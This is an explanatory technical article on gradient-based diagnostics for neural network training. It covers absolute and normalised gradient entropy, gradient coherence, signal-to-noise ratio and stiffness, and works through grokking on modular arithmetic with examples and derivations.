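# Gradient-based diagnostics for detecting memorisation and generalisation phases during neural network training

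## Memorising, generalising and what a gradient records

A gradient-based diagnostic is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's gradients during training to judge whether the network has only memorised its training examples or has also learned something that works on new ones. Some networks answer every training example correctly for thousands of steps while getting most new examples wrong, and then improve on the new ones quite abruptly. Researchers usually detect this change by testing the network on examples not used in training. A good enough gradient diagnostic could let them skip that test, or at least predict its result.

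### Training on addition modulo 97

Much of the research uses small arithmetic tasks, and addition modulo 97 is typical. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and subtract 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The complete table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on a random 1,882 of them and tested them on the other 7,527. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order, and chooses among 97 possible answers, so blind guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. Training accuracy is the share of the 1,882 training pairs that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the same measure for the 7,527 test pairs.

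A network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss is a single number for how wrong the formula's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares training to a ball on a hillside in the dark, which rolls a little way down, stops, and rolls again. In symbols, each step is

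θ → θ − ε ∇J(θ)

where θ is the list of parameters, J is the loss, and ε, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For small ε, each step lowers the loss by roughly ε times the squared length of the gradient.

Training programs often work with a batch, a small random group of examples, instead of the whole training set. Each example has its own per-example gradient, and the batch gradient is the average of these. Averaging removes information about how much the per-example gradients agree, so two batches can have the same batch gradient even if the per-example gradients all point the same way in one and nearly cancel in the other.

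Hanada's formula for the squared-error loss makes it easier to see what a per-example gradient contains:

∇ℓ = −(y − f(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂θ

Here y is the correct output and f(x) is the network's output. The first factor is the remaining error, and the second is the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. As the fit improves, the error shrinks towards zero in any network, whether it has learned addition or stored a list of answers. Shrinking gradients are therefore evidence only of fitting. Any information in the gradients about how the network gets its answers must be in the sensitivities and in how the sensitivities of different examples are related. A measure that combines the gradient's size and direction can change simply because the loss fell.

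Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, separately from the gradient of the loss. It matters most after the model fits the training examples, because the gradient of the loss is then small but the shrinking continues. The parameters can therefore keep changing while the model still gets the training examples right.

In one of Manir and Rupa's runs, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000. Chance is about 1% here, so 19.9% is well above it, although Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. Even in this textbook case, the network learned something during the "memorisation phase" that carried over to the test data.

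### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered and named this delayed generalisation. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on tables of arithmetic and other operations. Their most dramatic run was on division modulo 97, with half the table for training and no weight decay. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the remaining entries barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on those entries rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would reasonably have concluded that it had failed.

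The delay depends heavily on the setting. Power and colleagues found that it was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the steps allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

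The delay before generalisation also depends on chance. Manir and Rupa repeated their addition run from five random starting points. Four networks generalised after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had still not generalised after 400,000. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, completed 356 runs on modular addition and division with many combinations of settings, and 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. Nearly all the runs with strong weight decay did so, compared with fewer than 60% of those at the weakest level.

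Later work found grokking outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, using a somewhat unusual setup, though the effect was usually weaker than in arithmetic. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report a local version in a language model with 7 billion parameters, where groups of training texts reached a low and stable loss at different times and scores on related benchmark questions rose later. This evidence is less conclusive because it comes from ten snapshots of one model, and mostly from questions that the model ended up answering correctly. Selecting those questions makes a late rise easier to find.

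### Why the training loss is not enough

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example using addition modulo 5, with three training examples, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with these three entries and a network that computes the sum both have zero training loss, but only the network gives the right answer, 1, for the unseen pair 2 + 4. The training loss depends only on the outputs for the training pairs, so it cannot distinguish between them.

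The gradient also depends on the parameters, so it could differ even where the loss is the same. This is the basic reason for looking at gradients, though it doesn't show that they do differ. When the squared error is exactly zero, every per-example gradient is zero too. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never quite reaches zero, so there is still a gradient to measure.

Gradient-based diagnostics are most useful when a network is hard to test directly. Modular addition is easy to test, because the whole table is available and testing takes almost no compute. Testing is harder on other tasks. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017) point out in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* that a small held-out set gives a noisy estimate, while a large one takes examples away from training. For language models, Li and colleagues had to give each snapshot extra training in following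 instructions before they could test it on benchmarks. Researchers mostly develop these diagnostics on tasks where they are least needed, so the value of the work depends on whether the results transfer to tasks that are harder to test.

Mahsereci and colleagues used gradient statistics to decide when to stop training five years before the grokking paper. They compared the entries of the gradient with their spread across examples, and stopped once the entries were no larger than sampling noise would produce. The rule assumes that late training mostly fits chance patterns in the training set. In a grokking run, generalisation improves after the network has fit the training set, so such a rule could well stop the run too early.

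### What counts as memorised

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) calls memorisation "a vague and abstract concept", and researchers do use the word for different things.

In grokking studies, memorisation usually means a gap between training and test accuracy, and researchers choose their own thresholds. Kataria dates memorisation to the first step with training accuracy above 99%, and generalisation to the first step with test accuracy above 95%. Manir and Rupa use 99% for both. Under Kataria's definition, a network that learned the addition rule straight away would still have a "memorisation" step, because that step depends only on training accuracy. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. As Zhao notes, the probability that a network gives to the correct answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 without changing its accuracy, if some wrong answer remains slightly more probable. A diagnostic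 that changes before test accuracy may therefore have changed at the same time as test loss, which is much less impressive.

Random labels give a cleaner case, because no rule connects them to the inputs and fitting them has to rely on memorisation. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty networks on a standard set of small photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, stayed near chance on the test images, and disagreed with one another about images they had not trained on. The number of times a network had to process each example fell as the training set grew, so it was not storing the examples independently, as a lookup table would. It is also unclear how closely a network trained only on random labels resembles one that will later find a rule.

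Under the definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), a network has memorised an individual example if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. Testing this by retraining without each example takes a lot of compute, so many studies use deliberately mislabelled examples as a stand-in, as *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) notes. Feldman also argues that when data contain many rare cases, a network has to memorise some of them to get close to the best possible test accuracy. On this definition, a network can memorise and generalise at the same time, so the two are not successive phases. The review *SoK* (2023) also distinguishes memorisation from overfitting.

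The choice of definition matters because a delayed improvement on test data alone does not show that memorisation came first. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, built a counterexample from a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. They trained it on 25 noisy examples containing two patterns, starting from a state where it had learned only the stronger one. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 passes through the data, then fell sharply to near the training error as the network learned the weaker pattern. A linear network of this kind cannot reproduce the noise in its examples, so it could not have memorised them first.

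How far this result applies to ordinary grokking is debatable. Ersoy and Wiesner put the network in the trap themselves, and the training error fell at the same moment as the test error, so the change would have been visible in the training curve. Strictly defined, grokking is generalisation long after the network has fitted the training examples, so this was arguably not grokking. The result still shows that a late drop in test error does not prove a switch from memorising to generalising, and a gradient statistic that changed at that drop would not be a memorisation detector.

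### Tracking, forecasting and certifying

These statistics use different features of the gradient. Some, such as absolute gradient entropy, measure the size and spread of the entries in a single gradient. Others measure how closely gradients from different examples or batches point in the same direction. Another approach applies two batches in each of the two possible orders and measures the distance between the resulting parameters.

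A researcher might claim that any of these measures tracks generalisation, predicts it, or certifies it. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

A measure tracks generalisation if it changes when generalisation happens. Showing this requires recording the measure over several random starts and in runs that never generalise, because many quantities drift during any long run. The timing of the change also needs checking, because a before-and-after comparison can make a measure look "associated with grokking" even if it settles well before or after the transition. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports a measure of how many independent directions a network uses to represent its input numbers. It kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network generalised, and its value at the transition was three to five times its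 final value. The paper also cites a measure of periodic structure that settled about 1,700 steps before the transition.

Forecasting requires a threshold fixed in advance and a count of false alarms. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) provide both in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, although their measure uses the network's output probabilities, not its gradients. They tested it on 17 new runs, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. Their chosen rule caught four of the five, with a median lead time of 1,068 steps. It also raised an alarm in six of the twelve runs that never grokked, so most of its alarms were false. A looser threshold caught all five but raised false alarms in eleven of the twelve, while a stricter one caught two, with three false alarms. On another set of runs, the chosen rule caught nothing.

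A forecast of generalisation is almost impossible to judge without runs that fail to generalise. Among Kataria's completed runs, always predicting eventual grokking is right 83% of the time and requires no measurement. The failed runs should also have fitted the training set, because the training loss already identifies those that didn't. Manir and Rupa's fifth two-layer network is an informative comparison because it fitted the training pairs by step 2,000 and then never generalised. Their four-layer networks also never generalised from any of five starts, but Manir and Rupa's explanation for the same configuration elsewhere in the study is that weight decay was too strong for the network to fit even the training set.

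Certifying makes the most ambitious claim, that a value computed from training data alone shows that a network *has* generalised. If someone changed the answers to all 7,527 held-out addition pairs, the training run and every gradient statistic would be identical, but test accuracy would collapse. A certificate therefore always depends on the assumption that training and test examples come from the same source. Given that assumption, it needs either a theorem that bounds the test error or a threshold, fixed beforehand, that keeps working on new tasks and architectures and rejects networks that have perfectly fitted random labels. It would also apply only to a particular point in training, because test accuracy can later collapse while training accuracy stays perfect.

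## What gradient entropy measures

Absolute gradient entropy (AGE) summarises one gradient as a single number. If gᵢ is the gradient's entry for parameter i, then

AGE = −Σᵢ |gᵢ| ln |gᵢ|

where ln is the natural logarithm and an entry of zero contributes zero. Zhou and colleagues introduced AGE in 2025 together with NeuralGrok, a training method in which a small second network adjusts the entries of the gradient. They present AGE as a measure of a network's intrinsic complexity, and take a lower value to mean a simpler network.

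The formula looks like Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty about a chance outcome. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, Shannon entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Most of the difficulties with AGE arise because the absolute entries of a gradient, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1.

### The argument from weights

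AGE takes the formula that Golechha (2024) applied to weights in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* and applies it to gradients. Absolute weight entropy (AWE) is −Σ |w| ln |w| over the weights w of a layer. Golechha acknowledges that weights "do not form a probability distribution" and justifies the formula by intuition. The absolute value of a weight roughly indicates how strongly one neuron affects another in the next layer. Training should enlarge a few critical weights and shrink the many less useful ones, so AWE should fall, and Golechha takes the more concentrated weights as a sign of robust generalisation. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) uses nearly the same formula, without the absolute values, and similarly interprets high entropy as meaning that the network is still exploring or has become needlessly complex.

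One step in Golechha's argument, that a weight contributes more to the entropy as it grows, holds only for weights of size less than 1/e, or about 0.368. A weight of size x contributes −x ln x, which peaks at x = 1/e, falls to zero at x = 1 and is negative beyond that. Shrinking a weight from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore raises AWE, because its contribution goes from 0.179 to 0.367. Gradient entries affect AGE in the same way.

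Golechha also derives a formula for a layer that has not been trained yet, which makes the effect of scale easy to calculate. If an m × n layer has weights spread uniformly between −a and a, its AWE is about

mn (a/4 − (a/2) ln a)

For a layer of 200 × 200 weights, a common initialisation scheme gives a ≈ 0.122 and an AWE of about 6,370. Golechha's experiments use an initialisation scale of eight, following earlier work that induced grokking with large initial weights. Multiplying the weights in this example by eight gives a ≈ 0.98 and an AWE of about 10,200. At a ≈ 1.65 the AWE is zero. All three cases are untrained, and their weight distributions differ only in scale. AWE peaks at a ≈ 0.61, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor, starting from a ≈ 0.98, would raise it at first.

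The argument is also weaker for gradients than for weights, because a weight can be essential to the network's answers and still have a gradient entry of zero. At zero squared error, for example, AGE is zero whether the network has learned to add or has stored a lookup table. A low AGE on its own is therefore poor evidence that the network has found a simple solution.

### Separating size from spread

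Let S be the sum of the absolute entries, and let pᵢ = |gᵢ| / S be each entry's share of that sum. The shares do add up to 1, so they have an ordinary Shannon entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is the normalised gradient entropy. It runs from 0, when a single entry makes up the whole gradient, to ln n, when all n entries have the same absolute value. Replacing |gᵢ| with S pᵢ in the formula for AGE gives

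AGE = −Σᵢ S pᵢ (ln S + ln pᵢ) = S (H − ln S)

S depends on the gradient's size. H depends only on how evenly the gradient is spread over the parameters, and multiplying every entry by ten leaves it unchanged. AGE mixes the two, as three gradients with four entries each illustrate:

| Entries | S | H | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.386 | 0.921 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.386 | 0.184 |
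| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.367 |

The first two gradients point in the same direction and are equally spread out, but the second has an 80% lower AGE because its magnitude is smaller. The third is as concentrated as a gradient can be, yet its AGE is still higher than the second's, which is the wrong order if AGE measures complexity.

A fall in AGE is also ambiguous. If it drops from 0.921 to 0.367 during training, the gradient may have become less spread out, going from four equal entries to a single entry of 0.4. Or it may still have four equal entries that have shrunk to about 0.025, with no change in spread.

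In a large network, size probably matters much more than spread. Converting H into an effective number of entries, e^H, makes the two easier to compare. This number is 4 for four equal entries and 1 for a single entry. In *Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection*, Coifman and Wickerhauser (1992) use a very similar quantity, with squares instead of absolute values, and call it the theoretical dimension of a signal.

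A gradient with a million entries of 0.0001 each has an S of 100, an H of 13.8 and an AGE of 921. Halving every entry lowers AGE to 495. If S stayed at 100, H would have to drop to about 9.6 to produce the same fall, which means going from a million effective entries to about 14,000. That would be a drastic change in the gradient, whereas a halving in size is ordinary as the training loss falls.

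Shrinking a gradient slightly lowers AGE whenever H is greater than 1 + ln S. The million-entry gradient easily meets this condition, with H at 13.8 and 1 + ln S at 5.6, and most gradients of large networks should meet it too. So AGE will usually fall as a network fits its training examples, even if the gradient's spread stays the same.

### Entropy without normalisation

There are precedents for leaving out the normalisation, but they don't support comparing AGE between training steps.

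Coifman and Wickerhauser wanted the most compact way to write a signal, such as a speech recording, as a sum of simple waves. They needed a measure that is high when the coefficients have similar sizes and low when only a few are large, and entropy fits this well. They point out that normalising is unnecessary because every description they compare has the same total energy (the sum of the squared coefficients). The total energy of a gradient, however, changes during training. The gradient at step 30,000 may be thousands of times smaller than at step 100.

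Rényi's *On Measures of Entropy and Information* extends entropy to "incomplete" distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than 1 because the result of the experiment is not always observable. Rényi's formula divides by the sum of the probabilities, so for a gradient it would give AGE/S, which equals H − ln S. This quantity still depends on the gradient's size, but in the opposite direction, rising from 2.303 for four entries of 0.1 to 4.605 for four entries of 0.01. Rényi's definition also requires a total of at most 1, which the gradient of a large network can easily exceed, and gradients have nothing that corresponds to the unobserved results.

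### Comparing AGE between runs

The consequences below are deductions from the formula, not published findings.

AGE can grow with the number of parameters even when the gradient is no more complex in any useful sense. If a gradient has length 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and its n entries all have the same magnitude, AGE is ½√n ln n. This is about 461 for 10,000 parameters and 6,908 for a million, which is 15 times as large. H also grows with n, but dividing it by ln n gives 1 in both cases.

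Averaging the gradient over a larger batch reduces sampling noise. If noise makes up most of the gradient, quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the typical entry. An entry that shrinks from 0.001 to 0.0005 contributes 45% less to AGE, while H stays about the same as long as noise still dominates. Some programs sum the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, which multiplies every entry by the batch size.

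Many training programs clip gradients, shrinking the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. This changes AGE but not H, so AGE depends on whether the researcher records the gradient before or after clipping. Some programs instead clip each entry separately, which changes H as well.

Normalising every gradient to length 1 makes AGE depend only on the relative sizes of the entries. AGE then ranges from 0 when only one entry is nonzero to ½√n ln n when all entries are equal, so it is a reasonable measure of spread. It still generally differs from H because the entries' absolute values usually add up to more than 1.

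This last case matters for NeuralGrok because its transformed gradients have a fixed length. Jumps in gradient length can therefore make AGE jump only in ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues report a smoother AGE curve for NeuralGrok, and the fixed length may explain part of that, separately from any change in the network's complexity. Recording H for both kinds of training would test this with little extra computation, as would rescaling the ordinary gradients to the same fixed length before calculating AGE.

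### What normalised entropy still depends on

H fixes the problem of scale, but it also reflects things other than what the network has learned. For example, a tiny network might have two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its input x by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by w₂. When the input and weights are positive, the output is w₁w₂x.

With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the output is equally sensitive to both weights, and H = ln 2 = 0.693. Changing the weights to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves the output the same for every input, but makes it a hundred times more sensitive to w₂ than to w₁, and H falls to about 0.056. In larger networks, each neuron of this kind can be rescaled in the same way. A measure of the learned function's complexity shouldn't change when the function stays the same, but H, AGE and AWE can all change under this rescaling.

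H also depends on the coordinates in which the gradient is written. Four entries of 0.1 form a vector of length 0.2, and rotating the coordinates can turn it into a single entry of 0.2 with three zeros, which takes H from its maximum to zero. Coifman and Wickerhauser's method uses this dependence to search for the coordinates in which a signal has the lowest entropy. Golechha anticipates the problem for weights and argues that individual neurons are natural coordinates in the layers of a simple network, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them. This argument is reasonable for those layers but weaker for the main internal channel of a transformer, where Golechha mentions that features overlap.

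These objections are most serious for comparisons between networks. Within one run, the parameters keep their meaning from step to step, so a sudden change in H shows that the gradient has become more or less concentrated. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a change accompanies generalisation.

### Other quantities called gradient entropy

Several other measures have the same or nearly the same name, and results about one of them do not carry over to the others.

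A common alternative is histogram entropy, which is calculated by sorting the gradient entries into bins by value and taking the Shannon entropy of the share of entries in each bin. This measures how varied the values are, which can be the reverse of how evenly the gradient is spread over the parameters. Four entries of 0.1 all fall in one bin, so their histogram entropy is 0, although H is at its maximum. One entry of 0.4 and three zeros occupy two bins and give a histogram entropy of 0.562, although H is 0. A report of "falling gradient entropy" could therefore mean that the gradient is becoming either more or less evenly spread, depending on which entropy was used.

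Histogram entropy is useful for questions about storage and communication, such as how many bits it takes to send a typical gradient entry to another machine. *Learned Gradient Compression for Distributed Deep Learning* (2021) uses it to estimate that the gradients of the same layer on two machines share roughly 80% of their information. The entropy depends on the choice of bins. If the bins have a fixed width, the entries of a shrinking gradient eventually all fall into one bin and the entropy goes to zero. Scaling the bins to the range of the data avoids this.

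Yi, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-driven Dynamic Gradient Compression for Efficient LLM Training*, use differential entropy, the version for continuous values, to decide how strongly to compress gradients while training language models. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this entropy is

ln σ + ½ ln(2πe)

The second term is a constant, so under this assumption the entropy contains the same information as the standard deviation. Halving every gradient entry lowers the entropy by 0.693, whatever the network has learned. Yi and colleagues use this relationship to convert a change in entropy into a change in compression. They acknowledge that real gradients may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, but argue that the assumption is conservative. Using this entropy makes sense for compression, where the size of the values matters, but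 a fall in it is not evidence that a gradient has concentrated on fewer parameters.

The "entropy" that Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, define has no logarithm in it. For a learning rate η it is

(η/4) × the average squared length of the batch gradient

The term comes from the difference between taking one large training step and following the slope continuously. Take the loss ½θ², starting from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. One ordinary step leads to 0.9, while following the slope continuously for the same training time leads to 0.905. Adding (η/4) times the squared gradient to the loss and following the new slope continuously gives 0.9003, almost the same as the ordinary step. Training in finite steps therefore behaves approximately like continuous training on a loss that also penalises large gradients. Ziyin and colleagues call the extra term an entropy, by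 analogy with physics, because it represents the part of training that cannot be reversed.

This quantity ranks the example gradients differently again. The squared length is 0.16 for the single entry of 0.4, 0.04 for the four entries of 0.1 and 0.0004 for the four entries of 0.01, so the most concentrated gradient has the highest "entropy". The theory is meant to explain how the learning rate and batch noise shape training, including why gradients tend to balance between layers. It also gives a reason to read AGE curves with caution. In one image-classification run shown by Ziyin and colleagues, the gradient grew when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which they attribute to weaker pressure to keep gradients small. AGE would probably have risen too, because of the training schedule alone.

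The word "gradient" can mislead in a literature search. *Gradient entropy (GradEn)* (2025), for example, measures the irregularity of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels in images.

For studying generalisation, H and S are more informative as two separate curves than as one AGE value. H shows whether a gradient has concentrated on fewer parameters, and S shows whether it has shrunk. Neither shows whether the gradients of individual training examples point in similar directions, because both are computed from a gradient already averaged over the examples. The quantity in *Neural Thermodynamics* contains some information about this, since the average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance around it. But a high value could come from a large gradient shared by every batch or from batch gradients that point in different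 directions, and separating those two cases requires comparing the gradients with one another.

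## Theory linking agreement among gradients to generalisation

According to theories of gradient agreement, a network should do well on new examples if most of its training steps helped many training examples at once. The argument is that removing any one example would hardly change such a step, whereas a step that helps only one example would disappear without it.

### Shared and private directions

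Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed this idea to explain why networks that can fit random labels still generalise on real data. It is easiest to see with two training examples, a and b. Suppose there are two equally good ways to improve the network's answer on a, using separate parts of the network, and likewise for b. One way, c, is common to both examples, while the others, pₐ and p_b, are private. The two gradients are then pₐ + c and p_b + c, and their sum is

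pₐ + 2c + p_b

Gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to this sum, so they move twice as far along the shared direction as along either private one. If a thousand examples shared c, the parameters would move a thousand times as far along c as along any private direction.

Algorithmic stability links gradient agreement to generalisation. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example with another from the same source barely changes the resulting network. The network's loss on an example is then about the same whether or not it trained on that example, so training and test loss are about equal. Chatterjee argues that training starts out stable because the initial parameters don't depend on the data. Steps along private directions erode this stability, but steps along shared ones don't.

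*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates the argument with a linear model that has six weights, four training examples and one held-out example. In the "real" dataset, each example has a private feature and a common feature that predicts the answer for all of them. The common weight receives four times the average gradient of each private weight, so training from zero ends with 0.8 on the common feature and 0.2 on each private one. The output for the held-out example is 80% of the correct value. In the "random" dataset, the common feature carries no information, so each private weight grows to 1 and the output for the held-out example is zero. The model fits the training examples perfectly in both cases.

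### Coherence

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement with a quantity called coherence:

α = |average gradient|² / average of |per-example gradient|²

where |·| is a vector's length. The numerator is proportional to how fast the average loss falls in an ordinary small step. The denominator is proportional to how fast it would fall if every example could have its own separate step. Coherence therefore lies between 0 and 1. For four gradients of length 1, it works out as follows:

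| Four gradients | Length of average | α | 4α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All at right angles | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Two one way, two the opposite way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three one way, one the opposite way | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Multiplying α by the number of examples m gives roughly the number of examples that a step on a typical example helps, including that example itself. In the "real" dataset, α is 5/8 and mα is 2.5, because a step on any example helps that example fully and each of the three others half as much.

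In the last row of the table, three examples agree and one opposes them, which gives the same coherence as four examples that the network learns independently. A low α can therefore mean either that the examples are unrelated or that some of them conflict.

Unlike absolute gradient entropy, coherence stays the same if every gradient shrinks by the same factor. It does depend on how researchers sample the gradients. A single example always has an α of 1, and small samples tend to overestimate the true value. Averaging over batches of k examples raises coherence to

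kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

so a per-example coherence of 0.001 becomes about 0.09 for batches of 100. Values from different studies are comparable only after correcting for this.

### The stability bound

Chatterjee and Zielinski turn the argument into a bound on the expected gap between test loss and training loss:

gap ≤ (L²/m) Σₜ ηₜ √(2(1 − αₜ)) × Πₖ₍ₖ>ₜ₎ (1 + ηₖβ)

Here m is the size of the training set, ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and αₜ is the coherence just before that step, over the whole data source and not just the training set. The bound assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source. It also assumes that no per-example gradient is longer than L or changes at a rate above β as the parameters move.

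The proof compares two training runs that differ in one example. When a batch includes that example, the runs move apart by an amount that depends on how much gradients differ between examples. Each later step can multiply that distance by up to 1 + ηβ, so disagreement among gradients early in training can push the runs further apart than disagreement later.

Chatterjee and Zielinski call their bound "extremely loose" and consider it useful only qualitatively. The coherence term falls only from 1.41 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 0.5. In their main ImageNet experiment, mα peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 images, so α was at most about 0.0008, which lowers the coherence term by 0.04%. The growth factor is a bigger problem, since it reaches about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps if ηβ is 0.01.

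They also call α "a rather blunt instrument" because it averages over the whole network. Each layer's value is weighted by its share of the squared gradient, so a layer that does most of the memorising but has a small share hardly affects the average. They suspect that layer-by-layer coherence would give a tighter bound, but leave this as an open problem.

The proof also looks doubtful where it treats the original training example and its replacement as independent draws from the data source, with both gradients computed at the current parameters. After the first update, those parameters may depend on the original example. If the network has memorised that example, its gradient is close to zero while the replacement's may be large, so the two gradients can differ by more than α allows.

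### From signal-to-noise ratio to test loss

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, ask a narrower question: how much of a single step's improvement on the training set carries over to new data? They start from the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) of each parameter j:

rⱼ = g̃ⱼ² / ρⱼ²

where g̃ⱼ is the mean of that parameter's gradient over the data source and ρⱼ² is its variance between examples. A parameter with a mean gradient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a ratio of 0.01.

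The one-step generalisation ratio, R, is the expected drop in test loss divided by the expected drop in training loss. The derivation has four steps:

1. A training set of n examples has the average gradient g̃ + ε, and a test set of the same size has g̃ + ε′. The sampling errors ε and ε′ average zero, and each has variance ρⱼ²/n for parameter j.
2. Gradient descent with learning rate λ moves the parameters by −λ(g̃ + ε). If λ is small, the training loss falls by about λ(g̃ + ε)·(g̃ + ε) and the test loss by about λ(g̃ + ε)·(g̃ + ε′).
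3. Averaging over random training and test sets removes the terms that contain only one error, as well as ε·ε′, because the two errors are independent. The expected drops are λ Σ(g̃ⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n) for training loss and λ Σ g̃ⱼ² for test loss.
4. Dividing the second drop by the first gives

R = Σ g̃ⱼ² / Σ(g̃ⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n)

The extra ρⱼ²/n in the denominator is progress on accidents of the particular training set, which doesn't carry over. In terms of the signal-to-noise ratios, the result is

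R = 1 − (1/n) Σ Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/n)

where Wⱼ is the share of the expected training improvement that comes from parameter j. If every parameter has the same ratio r, this simplifies to nr/(nr + 1). With 1,000 training examples, R is 0.5 when r is 0.001 and 0.91 when r is 0.01, so even a weak signal can be enough when the training set is large.

The most important approximation is that the training and test gradients have the same distribution. This holds at the start, when the parameters don't depend on the training set, but becomes less accurate as the network fits that set. The derivation also assumes a small learning rate and plain gradient descent on the whole training set, without weight decay. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) extends this derivation to optimisers that scale each parameter's step differently.

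Liu and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits. They used ten training sets for each setting, with 1,000 to 15,000 images per set and up to half the labels randomised. The formula matched the measured ratio well early in training. The match later became less close, although predicted and measured values were still highly correlated across settings after 2,500 epochs. On small colour photographs the match was imperfect from the start, which they attribute to a type of layer that keeps running averages of its inputs. These correlations compare different settings at the same epoch, so they don't establish that the formula follows changes within one run.

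When only one training set is available, Liu and colleagues estimate rⱼ from the squared average training gradient, which includes sampling error. Noise alone produces an estimate of about 1/n. The simplified formula then gives an R of about 0.5, although the true R is zero.

### Stiffness and the algebra connecting the measures

Stiffness is how much a small gradient step on one example changes the loss on another. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) show that a step of size ε on example 1 lowers the loss on example 2 by about ε g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on the two examples. If g₁ = (3, 0), g₂ = (1, 2) and ε = 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.09 on example 1 and 0.03 on example 2.

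Fort and colleagues average this effect over pairs of different examples in two ways. Sign stiffness uses only the sign of g₁·g₂, while cosine stiffness uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.45 in this case. Both examples can come from the training set, both from held-out data, or one from each. They consider the mixed pairs directly related to generalisation because these show whether progress on a training example transfers to a new one. Measuring mixed pairs requires held-out data. Using only training pairs relies on their observation that all three kinds of pair behave similarly in their experiments.

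Coherence, signal-to-noise ratio and cosine stiffness contain much of the same information. Dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the total variance over all parameters gives an overall signal-to-noise ratio r, and

r = α / (1 − α)

If all m gradients have the same length, the average cosine between different examples is

(mα − 1) / (m − 1)

Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the one-step generalisation ratio is

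R = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

with α measured over the whole data source. This is the batch formula from earlier with n in place of k, so R is the coherence of gradients that each come from a complete training set of n examples.

The measures can still differ when gradients have different lengths, as they usually do late in training. Suppose nine examples are nearly fitted and have gradients of length 0.01 in the same direction, while a tenth has a gradient of length 1 at right angles to them. Cosine stiffness is 0.8, suggesting strong agreement. But mα is 1.0, the same as for ten gradients all at right angles to each other, because the large gradient dominates. Sign stiffness can differ even more, since it reaches its maximum of 1 even if every pair of gradients has a cosine of only 0.01.

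Rotating the coordinates doesn't change coherence or stiffness, but it can completely change normalised gradient entropy. Coherence and stiffness do change when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled in a way that preserves the network's output. An individual parameter's signal-to-noise ratio changes under rotation but not under this rescaling, which multiplies the gradient's mean and standard deviation by the same factor.

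### No threshold for the end of memorisation

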